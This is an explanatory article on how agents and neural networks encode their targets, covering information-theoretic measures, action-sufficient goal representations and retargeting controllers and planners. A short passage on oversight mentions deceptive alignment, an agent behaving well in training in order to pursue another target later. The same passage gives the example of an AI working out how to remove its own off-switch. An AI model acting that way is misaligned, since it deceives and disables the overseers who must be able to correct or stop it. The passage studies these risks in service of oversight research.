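# How Agents Represent Their Goals: The Information That Picks Out Actions Leading to a Target

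## What target information is and why an agent needs it

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and selects actions that change them. A thermostat is a simple agent, and a chess program is a more complex one. Many agents reliably bring about a particular outcome, called their *target* or *goal*. *Target information* is the information about the target that such an agent uses to distinguish actions that lead to it from actions that do not. Engineers have to put this information into the agents they build. Nobody writes the target into a trained neural network by hand, so researchers who study these networks try to find the target information, partly in the hope of learning what outcome a system is heading for before it gets there.

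### Agents, policies and networks

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard loop. The agent keeps an internal *state*, a summary of what it has observed so far. Its *policy* turns that state into an action. The environment responds with a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. Theorists often assume that the agent can observe everything relevant about the environment, in which case "state" means the condition of the environment, such as the temperature of a room or the position of every piece on a board.

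A *reward function* assigns a number to taking a given action in a given state. A *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards. In Murphy's diagram of an agent, the policy also has access to an internal goal, and the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its state with that goal. But an agent with only one target doesn't need an explicit goal, because its policy can simply map states to actions. In both kinds of agent, the *action-selection mechanism* is the part that turns what the agent knows and what it aims at into an action.

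In many modern agents that part is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds the results to a constant called a *bias*, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are the network's *activations*. Training sets the weights and biases (often both called "weights"), which usually stay fixed afterward. The network computes new activations for every input.

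### Measuring information in bits

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages, and measured information by the logarithm of the size of the set. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the *bit*. A switch with two stable positions stores one bit, and N switches store N bits. When some possibilities are more likely than others, the measure becomes *entropy*, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the average uncertainty about X. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

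Suppose a thermostat dial has four equally likely positions, 16, 18, 20 and 22 degrees, so its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A lamp lights for the two warmer positions. Someone who sees only the lamp can narrow the dial to two positions, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the lamp carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the dial. A lamp that was always on would carry no information about it.

### Why something inside must differ

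Paul Colognese, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term "Internal Target Information" and argued that every agent must have some. An agent's action-selection mechanism picks actions that lead to the target. To do so, it has to distinguish those actions from ones that lead elsewhere, which it can't do without information about the target. So the information must exist somewhere in the agent before the target comes about, because the agent uses it to get there.

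Two thermostats are in identical rooms at 18 degrees, and each can switch on either a radiator or an air conditioner. If one is set to 20 degrees and the other to 16, the right action is to run the radiator in the first room and the air conditioner in the second. The thermostats receive identical inputs but reliably give opposite outputs, so their mechanisms must differ, and the target information is what differs between them.

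The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had reached much the same conclusion about regulators in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In Ashby's set-up, a controller sets the target outcome, and a regulator must produce it despite outside disturbances. A regulator that can produce any of several outcomes needs information from the controller as well as information about the disturbance. The thermostat's thermometer supplies only the information about the disturbance.

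The argument assumes that the agent reaches the target reliably and that its choice of action affects whether it does. An agent that reaches the target by luck needs no information about it. If every available action led to the target, the agent would have no actions to rule out.

### A set point inside a network

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show what target information can look like physically. Call the room's temperature T and the set point G. The hidden units compute

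h₁ = ReLU(G − T) and h₂ = ReLU(T − G).

So h₁ is the number of degrees by which the room is too cold, and h₂ the number by which it is too warm. Each unit feeds its own output with a weight of 1. The thermostat runs the radiator if the first output is at least as large as the second, and otherwise runs the air conditioner. At 18 degrees the two thermostats compare as follows:

| Set point | Bias of h₁ | Bias of h₂ | Value of h₁ | Value of h₂ | Action |
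|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | −20 | 2 | 0 | radiator |
| 16 | 16 | −16 | 0 | 2 | air conditioner |

The weights into the hidden units are −1 and 1 in both networks. Only the biases differ, and they encode the set point explicitly. Editing them changes the temperature at which the room settles.

Rescaling the hidden units is enough to hide it. We can multiply the incoming weight and bias of h₁ by 3 and divide its outgoing weight by 3, then multiply the incoming weight and bias of h₂ by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10. Both outputs stay the same at every temperature because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. A negative α would not work, because the unit would then be active when z is negative instead of positive. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists this positive-scaling symmetry along with a permutation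 symmetry, under which reordering the hidden units also leaves the function unchanged.

Someone who opened up the rescaled 20-degree thermostat and looked for a 20 would find biases of 60 and −2 instead. The set point can still be recovered by dividing each bias by its incoming weight and reversing the sign, which gives 60/3 and 2/0.1, both equal to 20. This is the temperature at which each unit switches on. But the calculation only helps a reader who already knows that the input is a temperature and that the outputs run a radiator and an air conditioner. Nobody starts out knowing such things about the inner units of a large trained network.

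### How far the argument reaches

Colognese's argument shows that something differs between agents with different targets, or between runs of one agent that can take on different targets, but it doesn't support the claim that this something is a single stored item. For example, the network could be replaced with a table that lists an action for every whole degree from 0 to 40. Moving the set point from 16 to 20 would then change four rows, those for 17 to 20 degrees, and no row would contain the set point. The table would encode it only through where the entries switch from "radiator" to "air conditioner".

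Large agents probably can't consist entirely of lookup tables. Harwood argues in an online discussion that when there are more possible inputs than a program could store, a lookup table will give a different output for some input than a program that calculates the answer. This is some reason to expect a capable agent to use something more compact than a list of responses, though it could still be spread over many weights.

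The argument also doesn't separate target information from knowledge of the world. Suppose one thermostat has a set point of 20 degrees and an accurate thermometer, while another has a set point of 24 and a thermometer that reads 4 degrees too high. Both switch at the same moments and keep the room at 20. Someone who reads the second thermostat's set point and reports 24 as its target is wrong, because 24 on its thermometer corresponds to a room temperature of 20.

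Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a far more general version of this. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy, and show that any policy is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the true split. A planner that takes the best immediate action, paired with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does, is about as simple as an explanation can be. A planner that always takes the worst immediate action, paired with the opposite reward, is about equally simple. Their result is about behaviour alone, and looking inside an agent adds evidence. Even so, *High-level interpretability: detecting an AI's objectives*, an essay on finding targets inside networks, concedes that the properties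 it lists for an objective are too weak to distinguish it from the world knowledge that the same mechanism uses.

Agents with varied, long-range goals do need that world knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this, which is much stronger support than Colognese's informal argument. The proof concerns a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a goal as an input along with the situation. It assumes that the policy achieves goals made of up to n successive sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, the researchers compute a *world model*, an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. They do this by giving the agent either-or goals and inferring from its choices which alternative is more likely to succeed. The error in the estimate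 is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), so it shrinks as the agent can handle longer sequences of sub-goals. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes give no information about these probabilities.

They also tested this on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the model that can be recovered from them is less accurate.

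Planning works out a policy from the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the environment and the policy, and Richens and colleagues work out the environment from the policy and the goal. As with the thermometer, working out a target from a policy also requires a model of the world. Richens and colleagues claim to have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

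Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, presented a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must share the structure of the system it regulates. Richens and colleagues object that, under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy must be deterministic. A policy that does the same thing in every state would meet that condition, but few people would call it a model. Colognese's "must have information" claim is open to the same kind of objection, which is strongest when the target never changes.

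### Information about a target that never changes

If a factory makes only 20-degree thermostats, the set point has one possible value, so its entropy is log₂ 1 = 0 and nothing inside the thermostat can carry information about it in Shannon's sense. Yet the thermostat's biases still specify a target of 20 degrees and keep the room at that temperature.

How much someone learns from a message depends on which other messages could have been sent. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of two countries that each hold a soldier prisoner. Each soldier's wife receives the message "I am well". Country A lets its prisoner choose between that, "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". Country B allows only "I am well", so the wife of its prisoner learns only that her husband is alive.

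A fixed-target agent holds target information only relative to a set of targets it might have had. If a factory makes thermostats fixed at 16, 18, 20 and 22 degrees in equal numbers, the biases of any one thermostat carry 2 bits of information about its set point.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, apply the same reasoning to knowledge of the environment. They assume complete ignorance of how an environment with n states and m actions works, so every possible set of dynamics gets equal weight. There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and for any non-constant reward, each is the best policy in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log m bits. With three states and two actions, there are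 eight policies, so the agent needs 3 bits. This number depends on which environments the agent might have faced, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

To measure the target information in a trained network, we have to choose which other networks to compare it with. One reasonable choice is the set of networks that the same training procedure would have produced under other rewards, but other choices are possible and would give a different number of bits.

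### Fixed and run-time target information

A network that has learned to find cheese in mazes needs two kinds of target information. The first is fixed across mazes and specifies that the target is the cheese, not the red gem in the other corner. The second is the cheese's location in the current maze. *High-level interpretability: detecting an AI's objectives* calls this second kind run-time information. It has to appear in the network's activations, because the weights do not change between mazes. In the small thermostat network, the biases are fixed target information, and h₁ = 2, the present shortfall, is run-time target information. Adding a dial makes the set point an input, which moves it from the weights to the activations.

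According to the essay, the run-time kind should be easier to detect, and the definition of mutual information suggests why. The cheese moves from maze to maze, so a researcher can check which activations vary with its position. The fixed part is the same on every input, so within one network its entropy is zero and correlations across inputs can't identify it directly. To find it, a researcher needs some other comparison, such as with networks trained towards other targets or with the same network after a change to its weights.

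Something that varies with the cheese is target information only if the action-selection mechanism uses it to choose between actions. Varying with the cheese isn't enough, because the pixels of the maze image also vary with the cheese, and with the gem.

### Reading the target before the outcome

Colognese is interested in target information for its use in oversight. An overseer, meaning a person or system that can shut an agent down or retrain it, often can't identify the agent's target just by watching what it does, because different targets can call for the same actions for a long while. In a room at 10 degrees, the thermostats set to 16 and 20 both run the radiator, and they behave identically until the room has passed 16, even though their biases differ the whole time.

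Colognese worries about two more harmful cases. Training may leave an agent with a target that matches the intended one only in situations like those it trained on (*goal misgeneralisation*). Or an agent may behave well during training and testing because doing so helps it pursue some other target later (*deceptive alignment*). In both cases, good behaviour so far is weak evidence of the outcome the agent will eventually bring about. Colognese expects target information in an arbitrary neural network to be extremely hard to detect and interpret, and offers the idea as a research direction rather than a working method.

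An overseer could read an agent's fixed target information before the agent acts, and it would apply even to situations that have not come up yet. Run-time information is much more specific, but it appears only once the agent is in the situation. For example, an AI trying to remove its own off-switch would probably have to compute where the switch is and how people are guarding it. If an overseer found that the AI was using those facts to choose its actions, they could still switch it off.

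## Calculating how much goal information a choice of action needs

An agent usually needs much less information to choose its next action than to specify its goal. Suppose an agent stands at position 0 on a line and can step left or right. Its goal is equally likely to be at any of eight positions, from 1 to 4 steps away on either side. Specifying the goal takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but choosing the best step takes only 1 bit, because the agent only needs to know which side the goal is on.

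The general formula uses *conditional mutual information*. Write S for the agent's current state, G for its goal and A for the best action. Then

I(A;G|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G)

is the amount by which learning the goal reduces the uncertainty about the best action, for someone who already knows the state. At position 0, left and right are equally likely to be best, so H(A|S) is 1 bit. Learning the goal removes all of that uncertainty, so H(A|S,G) is 0 and the need is 1 bit. The figure for a whole environment is the average over states, weighted by how often the agent is in each.

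### Corridors and junctions

The amount of goal information the agent needs changes as it moves. At position 3, if the goal is equally likely to be at any of the other seven positions, six of them are to the left and one is to the right. Left is then a good guess, and the amount needed falls to 0.59 bits. At position 10, every possible goal is to the left, so the agent needs no goal information.

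*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the bottom of the stem, and the goal is at one end of the bar. All the way up the stem, the best action is the same for both goals, so the agent needs no information about the goal. At the junction it needs 1 bit. Beyond the junction it again needs none, but only because an agent that turned correctly is already in the arm that contains its goal. If someone placed the agent in a random arm, it would need 1 bit there too, to know whether to turn back. The value of I(A;G|S) therefore depends on which states and goals occur together.

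Goyal and colleagues also trained agents to use as little goal information as possible, by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. They measure this information by comparing the agent's policy for its actual goal with a *default policy*, the average of its policies for all goals, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when the distributions p and q are the same. At position 0 on the line, an agent following the default policy goes each way half the time, while one following the policy for any particular goal always goes one way, so the divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Agents trained with the penalty on two-room mazes learned to solve nearly all mazes of ten small rooms, while ordinary goal-conditioned agents solved fewer than half.

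This calculation works for any goal-conditioned policy, but for a bad one it gives the goal information the agent uses, which may be more or less than the task requires. For example, it would give a high figure for an agent that took a pointless detour for half of its goals.

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A;G|S) also measures how much one action reveals about the goal to an observer who knows the state. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses a similar idea to find the states in which a person's next action would best reveal their goal.

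### Relevant information

Attempts to measure the information a decision needs predate these agents. In *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006) asked how much an organism must find out about the world to act well. They defined *relevant information* as the smallest mutual information between state and action, I(S;A), that any optimal policy can achieve. It measures information about the state, for a single fixed task. It is zero if the same action is best in every state, and rises to H(S), the full uncertainty about the state, if every state calls for a different action.

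They also calculated how much performance an agent loses by using less information. They modeled a colony of cells that has to decide how many cells to risk on growth. In one version, the optimal policy needed 4.84 bits and gave the colony an average chance of about 0.28 of growing large enough to reproduce. With a policy that used only 1.73 bits, the average chance was about 0.27.

Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, applied the method to goals. Their *relevant goal information* is the least I(G;A|S) an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. They computed it for every cell of a grid world with six rooms, where any cell could be the goal. Agents needed the most in central cells, where the goal could lie in any direction, and less in remote ones. They often needed less in doorways than in the cells beside them, since only two of the four moves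 are useful in a doorway. Their need peaked in front of doorways, especially where routes to different doorways cross. As on the colony's task, the last bits improved performance little, and an agent with half of the optimal amount of goal information still achieved close to 90% of the maximum.

The agent also needs different facts about the goal at different points on its route. At a doorway, it needs to know whether the goal is in the next room, and once inside, it needs to know where in that room the goal is. So a goal representation that has to last for a whole journey may need to hold more information than any single step requires. On the line, likewise, an agent at position 0 should step right whether the goal is at 1 or 4, but from position 2 it should step left to reach 1 and right to reach 4.

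Tishby and Polani (2011), in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, extended the theory from single decisions to their future consequences. Their *information-to-go* is the number of bits needed to specify the agent's future states and actions, relative to a simple prior expectation about them. It counts information about the environment's responses as well as the agent's decisions. In a world of eight cells where the prior treats every cell as equally likely, each step whose result is certain adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits for the environment's response, even in a corridor where the agent has nothing to decide. *A space of goals* (2021) removes the environment's contribution to isolate the information needed for the agent's own decisions. For designing a goal representation, I(A;G|S) is more useful because it counts only information about the goal that affects the next action.

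### When a goal representation keeps enough

Let Z be a goal representation, computed from the goal and possibly from the current state as well. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, call Z *action-sufficient* if

I(A;G|S,Z) = 0.

In words, someone who knows the state and Z would learn nothing more about the best action from being told the full goal. They call Z *value-sufficient* if

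I(V;G|S,Z) = 0,

where V is the value of the current state for that goal under the best policy. This means that the state and Z are enough to calculate the value exactly.

Their own example is an agent on a line that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the goal. If later losses count for less by a factor γ per step, the value of being d steps away is −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ). Only the distance appears in this formula. With γ = 0.9, goals 3 steps to the left and 3 steps to the right both have a value of −2.71. For the eight goals, three possible representations compare as follows, in bits:

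| Representation Z | Kept about the goal | Missing about the action | Missing about the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Direction | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Direction and distance | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Distance keeps twice as much information about the goal as direction does, but none of it helps the agent choose a step. Direction is enough to choose a step, but it leaves four equally likely distances, and so 2 bits of uncertainty about the value. Neither value sufficiency nor action sufficiency therefore implies the other.

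Hyeon and colleagues give an exact expression for what a value-sufficient representation can miss:

I(A;G|S,Z) = I(A;G|S,V) − I(A;Z|S,V).

The first term on the right is the goal information still needed to choose the action once the value is known. On the line this is 1 bit, because two goals share each distance, one on either side. The second term is the part of that information that Z supplies, which is none of it if Z is distance alone and all of it if Z is direction and distance together.

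A missing bit limits how good the policy can get. Hyeon and colleagues measure a policy's error as the average divergence between the optimal action probabilities P(A|S,G) and the policy's own probabilities π(A|S,Z), and prove that it splits into two parts:

error = E[D(P(A|S,Z) ‖ π(A|S,Z))] + I(A;G|S,Z).

The first part is *modelling error*, the amount by which the policy falls short of the best use of Z. More data or better training can reduce it. The second is *representation error*, which stays the same however well the policy learns. Suppose an agent at position 0 sees only the distance to the target and steps right 90% of the time. Its error is 1.74 bits. Training could remove 0.74 bits by teaching it to step left and right equally often, the best it can do without knowing the direction. The remaining 1 bit is representation error.

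### An apparent contradiction

*HIQL* (2023), which introduced the method that Hyeon and colleagues set out to improve, proves that a goal representation good enough to compute the value function is also good enough to choose the best action. This does not contradict the example in the table, because the proof concerns a representation that depends only on the goal and gives the value of *every* state. An agent with such a representation can compute the values of positions −1 and 1 and step towards the one with the higher value. The distance code in the table changes as the agent moves and gives only the value of the agent's current position.

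The proof does not cover *HIQL*'s experiments, which used a representation that also depended on the state because it performed better. Goal-only representations also have a drawback. Hyeon and colleagues prove that if the value is zero only at the goal, a goal-only representation that gives every value exactly must distinguish every goal from every other. If two goals shared a code, they would have the same value in every state, including the first goal, where only the first goal's value should be zero. On the line, such a representation would have to keep all 3 bits. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) uses such a representation, describing a goal by its distances from all states.

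Another solution is to learn a *Q-function*, which gives a value for each action instead of one for the whole state. At position 0, a representation that gives the values of stepping left and stepping right also shows which is better. Hyeon and colleagues prove that a representation sufficient for the optimal Q-function is action-sufficient, as long as the policy breaks ties between equally good actions without using anything else about the goal.

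### The Discrete Cube experiment

To check whether these quantities predict success, Hyeon and colleagues built a world small enough for exact calculation. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid can move in four directions, pick up a cube and put it down. The grid has a red cube and a blue cube, and each of the 32 goals names one cube and the cell where it should end up. The researchers searched backwards from every goal to find the exact number of steps to it from each state and all the optimal actions. They calculated how much information each representation was missing over 120,960 pairs of states and goals.

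Besides 2,000 randomly generated representations, they tested four that they had designed by hand:

| Representation | What it keeps | Missing about the action | Missing about the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | gripper status, which cube, and displacements from agent to cube and cube to goal | 0 | 0 |
| Signs | the same, but only the sign of each displacement | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| Distances | gripper status and the two distances | 0.08 | 0 |
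| Value only | the optimal value | 0.23 | 0 |

Hyeon and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, so these figures may not be in bits, but they can still be compared with each other.

For each representation, the agent followed the best policy that the representation allowed, which averaged the optimal action probabilities over all the goals that shared the current code. It attempted each of 600 tasks 50 times, and each attempt could take up to 6 steps more than the shortest solution, with a maximum of 30 steps. Success was much more closely related to how much action information a representation lost than to how much value information it lost. The signs representation did well even though it had lost most of the detail about distance. The value-only representation did badly, and the distances representation did somewhat better. Among representations that kept nearly all the value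 information, success depended on how well they distinguished goals with the same value but different best actions.

The researchers calculated these policies instead of training them, so the modelling error was zero and all of the error came from missing action information. Success was therefore expected to depend on that information. The experiment also showed that a divergence between action probabilities was a good predictor of whether the agent finished the task, even though it does not measure how serious each mistake is.

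### Robot arms with learned representations

Hyeon and colleagues then used OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which agents learn from recorded data, without practising, how to reach goals. In the cube tasks, a robot arm has to move two, three or four cubes into a given arrangement. The agents had two levels, as in *HIQL*. A high-level policy proposes a subgoal about 25 steps ahead and passes on a ten-number representation of it. A low-level policy uses this representation to choose the arm's movements.

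The original method takes this representation from a network that learns to predict values. The new method trains it together with the low-level policy to predict good actions from the recorded data. Hyeon and colleagues prove that this should produce a nearly action-sufficient representation. The training loss cannot fall below H(A|S,G), the randomness in the optimal actions, and the missing action information is at most the amount by which the loss exceeds that minimum.

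The average success rates, with everything else in the *HIQL* agent kept the same, were:

| Task | Value-based representation | Action-based representation |
|---|---|---|
| cube-double-play | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| cube-triple-play | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| cube-quadruple-play | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| scene-play | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| visual-cube | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| visual-scene | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Results on the visual tasks, where the agent sees only pixels, are averaged over three training runs, and the other results over eight. Gains were smaller on data from a more erratic demonstrator. On cube-double-noisy, success rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. Even with a good representation, the two-level design wasn't the best choice on every task. GCIQL, an agent with no high-level policy, reached 0.69 on cube-double-play.

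A separate test makes it less likely that something else caused the improvement. Hyeon and colleagues replaced the high-level policy with correct subgoals from an optimal solution, and the low-level policy still succeeded much more often with the action-based representation, so bad subgoals don't fully explain the difference. The value function had no obvious fault either, since its estimates generally rose along the optimal path as they should. But the researchers could calculate the missing action information only for the grid, not for the robot arm, so the claim that the arm's value-based representation had lost this information is an inference from the success rates.

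The Q-function results fit the same explanation. On cube-double-play, a representation from a Q-function matched the action-based one at 0.42. On cube-triple-play, it reached 0.32, twice the rate of the value-based representation.

### Why the raw goal did worse

The full subgoal loses no information, so it is action-sufficient. But agents that used it directly succeeded in only 23% of attempts at cube-triple-play, compared with 41% for agents that used the action-based representation. Agents that used an autoencoder, which compresses the goal into a few numbers from which a second network can reconstruct it, succeeded in 24%.

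Hyeon and colleagues' explanation is that the high-level policy has to predict whatever it passes on. If it passes on a raw subgoal, it has to predict many details that make no difference to the next movement. On the line, it would have to pick one of eight positions to pass on the raw goal, but only one of two directions if it left out the distance. A mistake about the distance would then no longer matter.

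This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured how accurately the high-level policy predicted the two learned representations, and its squared error was lower for the action-based one (0.45 against 0.66 on cube-triple-play). They did not report this error for raw goals. They also warn that predictability depends on other things, such as how smoothly the representation changes from one subgoal to the next. Still, the result shows that action sufficiency is not the only property to aim for when one part of an agent generates the goal for another.

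### What the calculation assumes

Hyeon and colleagues' definitions take one optimal policy as given, which matters when several actions are equally good. Suppose north is the only best action for one goal, north and east are equally good for another, and the two goals are equally likely. If the chosen optimal policy breaks ties at random, the action carries 0.31 bits about the goal. A representation that gave both goals the same code would lack those 0.31 bits and fail the test for action sufficiency, but an agent using it could still act optimally by always going north. Relevant information accounts for this by taking the minimum over all optimal policies, which is zero here. So an agent whose representation is missing action information can't reproduce the chosen policy, but it may still earn as much reward.

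Near-ties cause a similar difficulty. Polani and colleagues imagine a quiz show with two doors. If one door hides 100,000 units and the other hides nothing, choosing the better door takes 1 bit. If the other door hides 99,999 units, the choice still takes 1 bit, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. They therefore calculated how much information an agent needs for a given level of performance, not only for perfect performance.

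All these calculations also require the probabilities of states, goals and optimal actions. In the eight-goal example these are assumed, and in the Discrete Cube a computer can list every case. For the robot arm there is only a limited set of recordings, and Hyeon and colleagues acknowledge that poor coverage could leave a learned representation further from action-sufficient than their theorem suggests. The task is harder still for someone examining a trained network from outside, who may not know which goals the network could have had or the best action for each.

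An action-sufficient representation contains the information needed to choose an action, but the policy may not use it. According to *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), existing methods all join the representation to the state and feed both into a standard network, so comparisons between representations have not tested other ways of using them. A policy could fail because that network never learns to extract the direction from Z. A probe might not reveal this failure, because it measures only what a separate model can decode.

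## Specifying the target in a controller or planner

An engineer who builds a controller or planner by hand must specify the target somewhere in the design. The target can be a single number or a function that scores whole situations. Its location in the design determines what the engineer must change to *retarget* the machine, which means making it pursue a different target while keeping its other abilities intact.

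### Set points and error signals

In *feedback control*, the target is a number called the set point. At each step the controller subtracts the latest measurement from the set point to get the *error*, then computes its action from the error. In the simplest version, *proportional control*, the action is the error multiplied by a constant.

Suppose a room starts at 10 degrees, the same temperature as the air outside. Every minute the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature T and the outdoor temperature. The set point is 20, so the error is 20 − T, and the heater adds 0.4 times the error every minute. In the first minute the error is 10, so the heater adds 4 degrees and the room reaches 14. In the second the error is 6, so the heater adds 2.4 degrees while the room loses 0.4, which brings it to 16. The room eventually settles at 18, where the heater adds 0.8 degrees a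 minute and the room loses 0.8.

So a set point of 20 reliably produces a temperature of 18. Engineers usually correct this with an *integral term*, a running total of past errors. Suppose the controller adds a tenth of the current error to the total every minute, and the heater supplies the total on top of the proportional amount:

| Minute | Proportional only | With running total |
|---|---|---|
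| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 17.8 | 21.0 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 21.1 |

The second room overshoots, then comes back to within a tenth of a degree of 20 by minute 16. It can settle only where the error is zero, because a nonzero error would keep changing the total. Once it settles, the total is 1, which is the heat the room loses each minute at 20 degrees.

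The engineer retargets either controller by changing its set point, the number from which it subtracts the measurement. With proportional control alone, the room settles at a temperature different from the set point, so holding this room at 20 degrees requires a set point of 22.5.

### Cost functions

*Model predictive control* compares the target with predictions, rather than with a measurement of the present as a feedback controller does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the controller as repeatedly solving a planning problem over a limited number of future steps. It uses a model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, adds up a *cost* for each sequence, and picks the one with the lowest total. It then carries out only the first action and plans again from the new state.

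The target is in the cost function. Take a controller that plans one minute ahead in the same room. Its model correctly predicts that the next temperature will be 0.9T + 1 + u, where u is the heat it adds. If the cost is the squared difference between the predicted temperature and 20, the controller adds 10 degrees at once and the room is at 20 a minute later. If the cost also includes u², as a penalty for using energy, the room settles at about 19.1, because closing the last 0.9 degrees would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the squared difference. The controller doesn't store the number 19.1, which results from the 20, the energy penalty and the behaviour of the room. An engineer can change the 20 or the penalty without changing the model.

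Sometimes engineers can solve the planning problem in advance. Zhu gives the example of the *linear quadratic regulator*, in which the next state depends linearly on the present state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. The best action is then a = −Ks, where s is the state and K is a matrix computed beforehand. The target is s = 0. To move it, the engineer measures the state relative to the new target and adds whatever constant action holds the system there. But K combines the costs with the dynamics, and the running controller no longer contains a cost function, so changing the penalty on energy use requires computing K again.

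### Goal tests and heuristics

Many planners search for a complete route before moving. They specify the target with a *goal test*, a function that returns "yes" or "no" for any state. A* search ("A star") also uses a *heuristic*, h, which estimates how many steps remain. A* keeps a list of the states it has found a way to reach, and repeatedly examines the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of steps taken to reach that state. If the state passes the goal test, the search ends. Otherwise, A* adds the state's neighbours to the list. If h never overestimates the number of steps remaining, the first route A* finds is a shortest one.

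Consider a grid with columns a to d and rows 1 to 3, named like the squares of a chessboard. A mouse starts at a2, the cheese is at d2, and a wall fills c2. The heuristic counts the columns and rows between a square and d2, ignoring the wall. Ties go to the square with the smaller h, then to the lower row. A* examines these squares:

| Order | Square | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
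| 2 | b2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | b1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | c1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | d1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | d2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With h = 0 everywhere, it would have examined all 11 open squares before reaching the cheese.

Suppose the cheese moves to a1, next to the mouse. If the engineer changes only the goal test, A* still finds the cheese, but it examines nine other squares first because the heuristic gives lower estimates to squares near d2. Changing only the heuristic leaves the route ending at d2. The goal test determines where the route ends, while the heuristic affects how long the search takes and whether the route is as short as possible.

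If only the goal test has changed, someone who reads the planner's target from its heuristic will get the wrong answer. The heuristic does contain target information, but its lowest point is still at d2.

### Evaluation functions

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game. Instead, it looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an *evaluation function*, for example by counting pieces. *Minimax* search assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, and chooses the move whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, which leave the program 2 or 5 pawns ahead, and two replies to move B, which leave it 3 or 4 pawns ahead. The program plays B, which guarantees a lead of at least 3 pawns.

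Minimax uses the evaluation function both as the target and as part of the world model, to predict the opponent's replies, so changing the function to retarget the program also changes those predictions. Say a teacher wants the program to lose to a beginner and reverses the function's sign. The lowest score after A is now −5 and the lowest after B is −4, so the program still plays B. It now predicts a beginner who is also trying to lose. A real beginner would try to win, and would leave the program 2 pawns ahead after A and 3 ahead after B, so A is the better way to lose. The teacher has to reverse the function for the program's own choices and keep the original for predicting the beginner's.

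### A target in no single weight

Colognese designed a toy planner, on paper only, for a maze that contains a mouse, a yellow star and a red gem. For every sequence of up to N moves, a world model predicts the outcome. The planner then scores each outcome and picks the sequence with the highest score. With the mouse at (mₓ, m_y) and the star at (sₓ, s_y), the score is minus the distance between them:

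V = −(|mₓ − sₓ| + |m_y − s_y|).

The highest possible score is 0, when the mouse is on the star. The gem's coordinates are also inputs to the function, but they don't affect V.

A small neural network can compute this. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), it needs four hidden units: ReLU(mₓ − sₓ), ReLU(sₓ − mₓ) and the same pair for y. The output is the negative of their sum. With six inputs, the first layer has 24 weights, of which eight are 1 or −1 and 16 are zero. All the biases are zero. The star's location is run-time target information, which arrives as an input in each new maze and isn't stored in the weights. The fixed part, that the mouse should go to the star and not the gem, is in the pattern of weights, which makes the network subtract the star's coordinates from the mouse's and ignore the gem's.

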